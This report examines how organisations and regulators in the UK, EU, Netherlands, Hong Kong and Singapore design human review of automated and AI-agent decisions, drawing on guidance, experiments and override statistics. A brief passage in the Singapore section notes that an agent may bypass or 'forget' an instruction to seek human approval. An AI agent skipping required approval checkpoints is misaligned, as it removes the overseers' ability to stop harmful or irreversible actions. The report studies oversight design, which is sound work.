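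For these reasons, the legal safeguards do not depend on such a calculation. Where the UK's Article 22C applies, for example, a lender can't refuse a request for human intervention because the review would cost more than it is worth. The formula is more useful for choices that the law leaves open, such as how many approvals to sample or which chatbot replies to check first. Even for these choices, the lender could set a minimum level of review for severe harms and use the formula only to decide how much more to review.

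### Generative systems and small outputs that add up

The selection rules are harder to apply to systems that write text. If the landlord's chatbot gives a wrong answer about benefits, a reviewer who checks only adverse or contested outcomes would probably miss it. A confidence score for a whole paragraph is also hard to interpret, because one sentence may be doubtful and the rest fine.

The landlord could instead select replies by subject, with an adviser reviewing those about benefits, and sample the rest at random. The sample matters because a tenant may ask "Can I get help with the rent?" without mentioning benefits, and the software may label the question as routine.

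Some outputs are too minor to review individually but matter a lot together. Suppose a council uses AI to write notes of its meetings with a family that receives support. One note describes a parent as "reluctant" when the parent was only tired. Correcting it hardly seems worth anyone's time, but after 40 meetings the file contains six such descriptions, and a new caseworker reads it before deciding whether to continue the support.

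A council that applied the formula to each note separately would almost never review one. If a note has a 5% chance of being misleading, a misleading note causes £4 of harm and the reviewer corrects half of the errors, the expected benefit of reviewing the note is 10p. But the harm is much greater if the family loses its support because of the whole file. The council should therefore review the whole file before the decision, and compare some of the notes with recordings or ask the family whether they are accurate.

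Reviewing outputs one at a time can miss small errors spread across many people. If an AI system summarises 500 job applications and slightly plays down career breaks in each one, a recruiter who reads a single summary may not notice. Comparing the summaries of applicants with and without breaks would be more likely to reveal the pattern.

### What the UK regulator is asking about AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, such as looking up records, filling in forms and sending messages. Suppose a benefits office uses one to read a claim, fetch bank statements, classify each payment, calculate the claimant's income and draft a letter. If the agent wrongly classifies a £300 repayment from a friend as wages, the claimant could lose the benefit even if every later step is correct.

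An officer who reads only the letter will find the arithmetic correct. The agent may also assign high confidence to the refusal, because the final calculation assumes the £300 is correct. If an agent carries out ten steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is nearly 10%.

It is also unclear which step counts as the decision. The refusal affects the claimant, but the classification of the payment largely determined the refusal. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* summarises a January 2026 report in which the UK regulator, the ICO, noted that automating complex tasks may embed automated decisions in them. The ICO's *Next steps* describes the report as early-stage thinking, not guidance.

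On 8 October 2026 the regulator, still using the ICO's name, opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the 37-page document covers six themes, including automated decisions, and does not create binding rules. The responses will inform the regulator's guidance and its planned statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

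Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests for evidence. Five concern automated decisions, including how logs can support decisions that an agent makes in several stages. Eight more concern transparency, including summaries after a task and records of what an agent did and whose data it used.

These records matter for selection as well as later investigations. If the benefits office logs each step, it can send every claim with an unusual payment to an officer. With only the letter, it can select claims by their result but not by the step where something probably went wrong.

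Organisations can't wait for the code, because existing data protection law already applies to agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the regulator's director of technology regulation, as saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". In its November report on online advertising, the Information Commission's Office concludes that agents create no new set of data protection requirements in that field, and that an organisation remains responsible when it lets an agent run a campaign.

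### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore already has more specific advice, though it is also non-binding. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published version 1.5 of its framework for AI agents in May 2026 and updated it in June. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) considers it impractical for people to oversee every agent workflow continuously at scale. It recommends checkpoints at which an agent must obtain a person's approval, and suggests four kinds of trigger:

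- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's area of work
- limits that users set themselves, such as a maximum price for purchases

In the benefits example, sending the letter would trigger a request for approval, but classifying the £300 might not. The office would have to recognise that the classification can determine the outcome and add its own checkpoint there, at least for payments that the agent has not handled before.

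IMDA also advises that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and can include a confidence score. A person can approve or reject a straightforward action, but may need to edit a complicated plan. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require written reasons. If no supervisor is available, the agent should not be able to proceed.

In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends building the approval requirement into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction to ask for approval. This seems wise, given that the models in *Act or Escalate?* differed widely in how readily they referred cases.

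The framework describes how the automation company Dayos handles its internal IT requests. Dayos considered how severe an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was feasible. Its agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. People handle the remaining 10%, including security changes, without the agent.

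These proportions suit IT requests but not benefit claims. Resetting a password again takes a minute, but a family that wrongly loses its income may miss the rent before an audit held every two weeks finds the mistake.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, lets its coding agent read files without approval but requires approval before the agent edits them. This reduces interruptions and makes sense for ordinary code, but reading personal data can itself be harmful. If an agent opens an employee's medical file without a good reason, nobody can undo the disclosure, so the organisation should restrict access in advance rather than rely on approval before edits.

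Adding checkpoints everywhere would not solve the problem either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow just because agents produce more work. An officer who receives 400 approval requests a day will probably approve most of them without much thought.

X0PA, a recruitment software company, has people approve the shortlist and the final selection. Both checkpoints are sensible, but the recruiter may never look at applicants the system ranks too low for the shortlist. Reading a random sample of their applications would help the recruiter check whether the ranking is reliable.

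## What makes a human review meaningful

Choosing the right cases for human review does little good if the reviewer cannot find an error or has no power to correct it. Human involvement is meaningful when someone considers the case and has the information, competence and authority to change the outcome. If the reviewer's role is only symbolic, the decision still counts as solely automated under EU and UK law, as an Amsterdam court found in a case against Uber. In a draft impact assessment of its guidance, the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

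### A loan refusal under proper review

This illustrative case combines advice from several authorities. A hospital porter applies to borrow £9,000 and would repay £300 a month. The lender's system scores the application 540, below the cut-off of 600, and proposes a refusal. The lender does not send a letter yet, because an officer must review the application while they can still change the result.

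The officer first opens the application, payslips and bank statements with the score hidden. The Dutch authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) explains in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that people tend to hold on to the first information they see, an effect known as anchoring. Seeing the words "high risk" first may affect how the officer reads everything else.

The latest payslip shows £1,300, but it covers only the first two weeks of a new job, so the officer estimates the porter's monthly income at £2,600. Two regular payments on the bank statement are unexplained. The officer notes provisionally that they will probably approve the application, but need to find out what the payments are. The EDPS notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that clinicians in some radiology departments also make an initial judgement before they see the AI system's recommendation.

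The officer sees the score only now, along with the main reason for it, low income. The system had treated the £1,300 as a full month's pay. An officer who saw only the number 540 could not have found this mistake. The AP makes the same point about a risk score of 0.5, which means little to a reviewer who doesn't know what it is based on or how it compares with other scores.

The officer then looks for evidence outside the system by telephoning the porter, who sends the new employment contract and explains that the two payments are for childcare and a car loan. The AP accepts that reviewers sometimes need to contact the person, but warns that asking for more information can burden them and that special limits apply to sensitive data. If the porter's pay had fallen because of illness, for example, the officer would need to know when full pay resumed, but not the diagnosis.

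After outgoings of £2,400, the porter's correct income leaves £200 a month, which is £100 less than the repayment. The officer refuses the loan, as the system proposed, but for a different reason, and could have approved it if the figures had allowed.

The officer records the provisional view, the system's mistake, the telephone call and the calculation. The letter to the porter gives the income and outgoings the officer used and explains how to respond. The porter replies that the car loan, at £250 a month, ends next month. A second officer checks the loan statement, finds that the porter will soon have £450 left each month, and approves the application.

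The UK's rules on automated decisions did not entitle the porter to this second review, because the first officer was meaningfully involved. The PCPD recommends that, as far as possible, organisations give people a way to comment, seek an explanation or request human intervention whenever an AI output may affect them significantly. It does not distinguish between decisions with and without meaningful human involvement.

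### The same refusal with one click

Suppose a different officer opens the porter's file and sees a red banner with the score and the word "refuse". Confirming the refusal takes one click, while approving the loan requires a form and an explanation to a manager. The officer confirms the refusal after 20 seconds. The porter receives a letter saying that a member of staff has reviewed the application, but the lender's records still show an income of £1,300.

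Both officers refuse the loan, so the outcome alone does not show which review was meaningful. The first letter includes a calculation that uses an outdated figure, so the porter can reply with a correction, while the second letter contains nothing specific to correct.

The screen's design encourages the officer to agree quickly. The AP warns that a red risk score in a fraud detection system can suggest guilt where there is none, and prefers a neutral display. An officer with a long queue also has a good reason to agree with the system if agreeing takes one second and disagreeing takes ten minutes. The lender could require a short written reason for either decision. The AP expects trained reviewers to be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it.

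Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it acted alone. The EDPS does not present this as an interpretation of the law, but it is a sensible rule for the lender. The lender would have to offer the porter the safeguards for solely automated decisions unless it could show that its officers do more than click to approve the system's recommendations.

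### What three regulators expect of a reviewer

The ICO, the AP and the PCPD have each described what a reviewer needs. The ICO sets out five criteria in its draft guidance of March 2026, and the PCPD gives a list in its 2024 guide. The Dutch AP consulted on its tool in March 2025 and published the final version that July, after companies, experts and others had responded, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). All three documents are non-binding guidance.

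| Condition | UK draft (ICO) | Dutch consultation text (AP) | Hong Kong guidance (PCPD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Power to overrule the system without fear of punishment | Disregard, override or reverse abnormal outputs, and interrupt the system where appropriate |
| Competence | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Ability to make the decision without the system, and a general grasp of how it works | Understanding of the system's capacities and limits "to the extent possible" |
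| Information | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | All relevant factors, including some the system does not use | Information about the output from the supplier |
| Time | Not among the five criteria | Enough for the decision in question, with no fixed figure | Not on the list |
| Independence | Active involvement with a real influence on the outcome | Room for the reviewer's own judgement, free from pressure to serve the organisation's interests | Awareness of automation bias |
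| Timing | Before the decision takes effect on the person | One or more points before the final decision | Control of the decision-making process for high-risk systems |

The AP's final tool keeps the consultation text's four themes: people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the AP also expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the AP left open when an outcome counts as a decision and when it affects someone significantly, and planned separate work on the second question.

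The regulators differ most on what information a reviewer needs, as two examples about lateness show. In the ICO's example, an HR manager's review of the clocking-in system's data is enough for meaningful involvement. In the AP's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A manager who read only the clocking-in data would confirm the lateness but would not learn about the appointment.

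The ICO asks more of reviewers once someone has challenged a solely automated decision. The reviewer should then have access to all the original facts and consider any new evidence from the person. It would be better to look for such evidence before the decision too, at least when something in the file seems odd. The AP gives the example of an empty address field, which a system might treat as suspicious when it is empty because the person's address is protected.

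Reviewers need both formal permission to change a result and the practical ability to do so. In another of the AP's examples, a manager receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and sees immediately that the system has picked the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change the record. The problem was more serious in Poland's public employment services, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. A trainer also warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it", according to research that the AP cites, and advisers rarely corrected them.

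The competence a reviewer needs depends on the case. A loan officer may understand household budgets but know little about statistics, and a data scientist may never have read a loan file. The AP suggests that a team can share the work when one person cannot master both fields. The lender could have loan officers decide on applications and consult a colleague who understands the model. A team of only data scientists might explain the porter's score correctly but miss that the payslip covered only half a month.

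Independence is harder to define because a reviewer can have every other advantage and still follow the organisation's wishes. The AP imagines an intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of insurance policyholders too often. The EDPS includes "fitting intentions" among its four conditions for effective oversight, alongside the means to intervene, access to information and the ability to override. It places most of the responsibility for reviewers' intentions on the employer, since targets and workplace culture shape what reviewers try to achieve.

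Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how human review can fail. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two did not match. In theory, staff were responsible for checking the notices and could override them. Investigations found that many staff processed notices without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. A lender would create a similar incentive if it paid reviewers a bonus for closing files.

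The regulators agree most closely on timing, though some details remain unsettled. Under the ICO's draft, designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement in a decision. The AP considers a review less meaningful if the reviewer only checks a finished output, especially if nobody knows how the algorithm produced it. A thorough analysis at that point can still be meaningful. An officer could therefore check the porter's income before the system calculates the score. This would catch the half-month payslip earlier, but someone would still have to review the refusal itself.

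### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) gives the most detailed list of controls. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess their own arrangements and does not intend it as a formal test of compliance. Most of the controls would work just as well in a private lender's loan department.

The EDPS divides the controls into those for any system that may affect individuals and those for systems whose operators can intervene. Only a few controls depend on how much is at stake in the decision.

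| Where the controls apply | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals | Written roles and escalation procedures; training on past failures and automation bias; plain-language explanations and confidence scores; accessible appeals; analysis of the causes of failures; rotation of reviewers; periodic tests of how they decide without the system |
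| Systems whose operators can intervene | A written power to override; a power to halt the whole system; a maximum workload per shift; no other tasks during reviews; a record of every override; planted errors; samples of decision logs |
| High-stakes decisions | More than one independent reviewer; compulsory breaks after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions |

The checklist is therefore only partly scaled to risk. The EDPS states in its introduction that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight, and that lighter arrangements may be enough for lower risks. But it does not say, for example, how the workload limit for a chatbot's supervisor should differ from a loan officer's. Each organisation has to work that out from its own risk assessment.

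The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as those in disciplinary proceedings or on the withdrawal of funds. The reviewers can work one after the other or in parallel. A second reviewer who checks the first one's conclusion can correct it, but is also likely to be influenced by it. Reviewers who work in parallel without seeing each other's answers avoid this influence, but the organisation then needs a way to settle disagreements. The checklist includes a documented tie-breaker, with escalation to senior management where necessary.

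Suppose each of the lender's officers misses 40% of wrongful refusals. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. In practice their mistakes are probably related, since both officers would read the same misleading document if the porter's file contained a forged statement or someone else's debts. A second reviewer adds most when one of the two reviewers has a different source of information, such as a conversation with the applicant.

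The power to halt the system is needed because overriding individual decisions doesn't fix the fault behind them. An officer who finds three half-month payslips in one morning can correct those three applications, but the system will keep misreading payslips from other people who have just changed jobs. The EDPS wants operators to be able to pause or stop the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risking reprisals. The PCPD suggests including a similar power in an incident plan, with designated staff to press the "pause" or "stop" button. If those staff are not the reviewers, the reviewers need a quick way to reach them.

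Planted errors test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and immediately telling screeners whether they spotted the weapon. The lender could add an invented application in which the system has read a salary of £3,100 as £310. The EDPS recommends recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, but only if the test does not impair their performance or affect real people. The lender would have to make sure it did not send the invented applicant's refusal letter to a real person with the same name.

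Such tests are limited because the lender can only plant errors it has thought of. A missing digit is easy to invent and fairly easy to notice. It is much harder to create a convincing test for a score that unfairly penalises people who have recently moved to the country, because the officers may share the assumption behind the score.

The EDPS also recommends sampling decision logs and gives 10% as an example rate. The sample should contain different kinds of outcomes, including positive ones. Sampling logs can show how reviewers behave, unlike sampling only automated outputs. If the logs record when an officer opened and closed each file, an auditor could find that one officer never opened the bank statements.

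### Two reviewers and 400 files

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload but gives no number, so an organisation has to calculate one. Suppose the lender's system proposes decisions on 400 applications a day, and two officers review all of them. If each officer works seven hours without taking a break or making a phone call, they have 840 minutes between them, or 2.1 minutes per file to read the application, decide and write the record.

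If a review like the porter's takes 20 minutes, two officers can complete 42 a day. Reviewing all 400 applications would take just over 19 officers. If 120 of the applications are proposed refusals and the lender reviews only those, it needs about six officers, or about 12 if two people review each refusal independently. Its two current officers could spend seven minutes on each refusal.

One could reasonably object that not every file needs 20 minutes. If 350 of the 400 took one minute each, the officers would have nearly ten minutes for each of the other 50. Experienced officers probably work roughly this way. But they have to recognise the difficult files within the first minute, and the porter's file, with its low income and low score, looked simple.

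The AP says the ideal review time depends on the decision. It recommends going through the process several times with the reviewers to find out how long they need, and treats a minimum number of decisions per day as a warning sign. The lender should therefore measure the review time before setting a quota. At 20 minutes per file, an officer can review at most 21 files per shift, and fewer with breaks. A quota of 200 would technically satisfy the checklist but still leave officers only 2.1 minutes per file.

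The other controls also take time. A 10% sample of 400 logs is 40 files a day. If an auditor spends 20 minutes on each, the audit takes 800 minutes, almost as long as both officers together spend on all their reviews. The lender can sample fewer files or check most of them more briefly. But if it doesn't budget for checking the reviews, it will probably not find out whether they work.

### What an override rate reveals

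An override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. It is easy to measure, and the AP considers it a starting point for further investigation. However, on its own it is weak evidence of the quality of the reviews.

Suppose two officers each review 1,000 proposed refusals, 50 of which are wrong. The first officer overrides 50 refusals, including 45 of the wrong ones. The second also overrides 50 but chooses almost at random and corrects only three. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first leaves five people wrongly refused and wrongly approves five others, while the second leaves 47 wrongly refused and wrongly approves 47 others.

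A very low override rate is equally ambiguous, since the system may almost always be right or the reviewers may approve whatever it proposes. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This may reflect justified trust in the system, but the EDPS considers that it also raises questions about how independently the officers judged each case. Answering them requires knowing how often the system was wrong and whether the officers disagreed with it in those cases.

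The EDPS therefore suggests measuring the error detection rate as well as the frequency of overrides. In the example, the first officer detects 90% of the errors and the second 6%. This rate is hard to measure because an organisation rarely knows which outputs are wrong. It can plant errors to create some cases with known answers. It can also compare outputs with the decisions of another officer who decides a sample of cases without seeing the score, though that officer makes mistakes too.

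Comparing override rates is more useful than looking at a single rate. If the lender distributes files at random and one officer overrides 8% of them while another overrides 0.5%, at least one officer is probably doing something wrong. If the rate halves in the week after the lender doubles the workload, that suggests the officers have stopped looking closely. Neither pattern is proof, but either gives a manager good reason to read some of the files.

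Counting overrides can also change how reviewers behave. The AP warns that monitoring may make them less willing to question an algorithm. Officers who believe management wants a low override rate will be tempted to leave doubtful refusals alone, while those who believe it wants a high rate may change a few correct decisions to look attentive. The lender should use the figures to improve the process and explain this to officers.

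A high override rate raises the question of whether the organisation should use the system at all. The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has design flaws, and that organisations should not put it into production until they have dealt with the risks. Its 2025 report gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system with confidence.

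The EDPS does not define "frequent", and what counts as frequent depends on which outputs the organisation reviews. Suppose the lender's system processes 1,000 applications and refers the 100 it is least sure about to officers, who change 40. The officers have overridden 40% of the outputs they reviewed, but only 4% of all outputs. The system may still be working as the lender intends, by referring the difficult cases. Before concluding that, the lender should check a sample of the other 900, which nobody has reviewed.

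The warning also gives an organisation that wants to keep its system a reason to prefer a low override rate, and the easiest way to get one is to give reviewers less time. The organisation should therefore treat a fall in overrides as evidence of a better system only if reviewers are still catching the planted errors.

### The 2027 action on recruitment

European regulators will soon examine how employers handle these questions. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI-driven decisions, as the subject of its sixth coordinated enforcement action, which will start during 2027. National authorities can join voluntarily. Those that do will focus on tools that screen candidates, and on enforcing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access.

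The EDPB has not published the questions that authorities will ask, but to apply the first right, authorities will need to establish whether a recruiter was meaningfully involved in each rejection. An employer that says "a human always decides" should expect to need records of who read an application, what they could see, how long they took and whether they could have invited the candidate to an interview anyway.

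## Whether human reviewers catch errors and bias

The Asian scales and the European threshold are both based on the assumption that adding a human reviewer makes a decision safer. An employer's records can show that a recruiter read an application, but not that this helped the candidate. Researchers have tested the assumption mainly in experiments, because they can then control which recommendations are biased and compare people who see them with people who don't. The results are mostly discouraging, though they depend on what the reviewer can see and do.

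### Hiring and lending with a fair or a biased system

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and a longer 2025 report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

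The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they already knew, so they gave 528 members of the public two tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the second, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

The researchers then trained systems to predict who would do well. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems did not use gender or nationality.

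Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. A group of 460 decided alone, 474 had recommendations from a fair system, and 477 had them from a generic one. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, a warning that few reviewers get at work.

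Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic system as often as the fair one. Even when a system strongly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

| Average result | No AI | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: units repaid by the applicants the professionals chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
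| Lending: units repaid by the applicants the system recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the applicants the professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the applicants the system recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better with a system than without one, and those without one did no better than random choice. The professionals would have earned more by always following the recommendations. But the systems were trained on the same 528 people they ranked, so their advantage would probably be smaller with new applicants.

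The professionals often ignored the systems, but the recommendations still changed whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. According to the conference paper, the preference for women disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The report is less clear. One passage says gender discrimination was lower with both systems, but a breakdown shows the reversal mainly among male professionals. The findings on nationality are more consistent. The generic system made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the fair system did not remove the German professionals' bias against them.

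A small influence on each choice can add up. Suppose a system compares 1,000 pairs of equally good candidates, each with one German and one Italian, and always recommends the German. If reviewers follow it 55% of the time, they choose 550 Germans and 450 Italians, even though every reviewer can truthfully say that they often disagreed with the system.

Gaudeul and colleagues attribute their results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system's advice, rather than to automation bias, the tendency to accept an output without enough scrutiny. In their view, the professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more often when they agreed with it. But those preferences affected choices about as strongly with either system as without one. The generic system seems to have added its own bias to the reviewers'.

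The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also said they could not judge the system or themselves without learning how their decisions had turned out.

The professionals in the experiment saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic system did, and could not check a payslip or call anyone. The loan officer in the earlier example had the payslip, and so found the mistake about the porter's income. The JRC's results are therefore good evidence that people do not reliably resist bias when they know no more than the system, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who have information of their own.

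### When reviewers copy the recommendation

Participants followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). The researchers recruited members of the public online and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could check that participants were paying attention.

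Each participant first chose candidates without AI and then saw simulated recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. In the severe version, the system recommended only white candidates or only non-white ones.

Participants had to choose three people, so their selections normally had a white or a non-white majority. For well-paid jobs, they chose a white majority 49% of the time without AI. This rose to 90% when the system recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white ones. With moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the system's recommendations. Even among people who considered the recommendations poor, the probability of choosing a white majority for well-paid jobs was almost 45 percentage points lower when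 the system recommended only non-white candidates than without AI.

These figures probably overstate what would happen in a careful recruitment process. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so someone with four minutes to choose may reasonably use the system's recommendation as a tie-breaker without accepting a worse candidate. Most participants were not professional recruiters, and the researchers discarded some of the data because of an error in the recommendations shown. But recruiters also choose between similar candidates in a hurry, and an employer that uses one biased system for thousands of applications would break all those ties in the same direction.

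The 90% and the JRC's 55% measure different things, since the 90% counts majorities in a group of three and the 55% counts choices within a pair. The tasks also differed. The JRC's professionals saw applicants who differed in income, education and interview score, and many had firm views on which of these mattered. Neither experiment supports a fixed estimate of how often people defer to AI, so a lender cannot use either figure to predict what its own officers will do.

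Expertise helps reviewers somewhat in catching AI errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer, both groups made more mistakes than people who saw no suggestion. When shown only the AI's label, the tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and the online participants in 75.5%. Highlighting the relevant passages in the text did not notably change over-reliance.

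### How often officials override a system

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to know which outputs are wrong, so studies often report how frequently officials depart from them. The rates tend to be low, as two older figures illustrate. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate risks such as reoffending, and the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they departed from its assessment in about 3% of cases. Under Poland's former scheme for sorting job seekers, advisers changed fewer than one in 100 profiles, according to research published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation.

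The Polish figure is easier to interpret because some advisers were under pressure not to make corrections. The Catalan figure is as ambiguous as the one for VioGén, the Spanish domestic violence system.

An override rate gives an upper limit on how many errors reviewers can have corrected. Suppose staff change 3% of a system's ratings. If 3% of the ratings were wrong, the staff may have corrected every error. If 20% were wrong, they corrected at most 15% of the errors. A low override rate is therefore reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the system is accurate.

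Evidence of whether reviewers catch errors is hard to get when the system makes predictions about people. If a prisoner rated as high-risk never reoffends, the rating may have been wrong, or it may have led to closer supervision that prevented reoffending. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a related problem in recruitment. A reviewer who has to protect candidates' rights cannot simply adopt the developer's statistical definition of fairness, because EU discrimination law depends heavily on context. If people disagree about what the fair outcome was, it is hard to show that automation bias led the reviewer away from it.

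A high override rate does not prove that human review is good either. Professionals in the JRC's study rejected nearly half of even the strongest recommendations, and doing so did not improve their choices.

### What UK employers do with low scores

*Recruitment rewired*, a report by the UK regulator, the ICO, describes how managers treat low scores from recruitment tools. It draws on conversations with more than 30 employers that took part voluntarily, and is not an audit. The ICO concluded from these conversations that many employers were automating recruitment decisions, though most of the participants thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected the candidates themselves.

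The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. One case study in its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The green candidates in the same round get a proper review.

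The candidates who most need a review are the least likely to get one. If the tool has misunderstood a good candidate's answer, it has probably rated that candidate red. A mistaken green rating matters less to the candidates, because the manager will read the application and an interview may reveal the mistake.

The volume of applications probably helps explain why managers work this way. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person 833 hours, or almost 21 weeks of full-time work. The company uses the tool partly to avoid this. The ICO says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in every decision or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. The second option is more honest than having someone click through 9,000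 rejections, and it may be more useful to a candidate who knows that the tool made a mistake.

The ICO examined how employers organised recruitment, not what happened to candidates, so its findings do not show how many good applicants they missed. Most of the employers probably do not know either, since only a few regularly checked their results for bias.

Survey results are more reassuring. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs. About two-thirds said they did so significantly, and only 2% reported no oversight. But an employer whose managers glance at candidates rated red could sincerely say that it checks outputs. People may also misjudge their own behaviour. In the JRC experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relation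 between how much professionals said they had relied on the system and how often they had followed it.

The impact assessment also reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and suggests that the true figure is low because many systems "retain a level of human involvement". In the recruitment findings, however, employers described their tools as decision support and the regulator often disagreed, so the 1% may partly reflect whether businesses recognise their decisions as automated.

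### Green's argument against relying on oversight

If reviewers often fail, requiring human review could cause harm as well as do too little good. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies that prescribe human oversight.

Green's first objection is that people generally cannot judge reliably how good an algorithm's prediction is or when to override it, as these policies require, and their overrides may introduce new mistakes or bias. The second, which builds on the first, is that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms because they assume that oversight works. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official gets the blame,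 and less falls on the people who chose the algorithm and the company that sold it.

Suppose a benefits office wants to buy a fraud detection system that wrongly flags one claimant in ten. That error rate might stop the purchase if nobody reviewed the flags, but the office may accept the risk if a caseworker checks each one, even though nobody has tested whether caseworkers can tell false flags from true ones. If they can't, claimants are worse off than if the office had never considered human review.

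Green wants algorithms to stay supervised, but with institutions carrying more of the responsibility. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the agency went ahead.

One good reply to the first objection is that many experiments test reviewers in poor conditions. Someone with four minutes and no independent information will struggle to correct a system, but regulators recommend giving reviewers enough time and information. There is little direct evidence on whether this works in lending. *Crediting humans* describes a lack of empirical understanding of the real-world conditions that affect joint decisions by people and systems, and sets out to study them in consumer credit.

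Another reply is that removing the system may not help. The professionals in the JRC experiment were biased without AI and chose no better than chance. A flawed system with a flawed reviewer could still improve on what an organisation did before. But this has to be shown in each case, and the generic system in that experiment left Italian applicants worse off.

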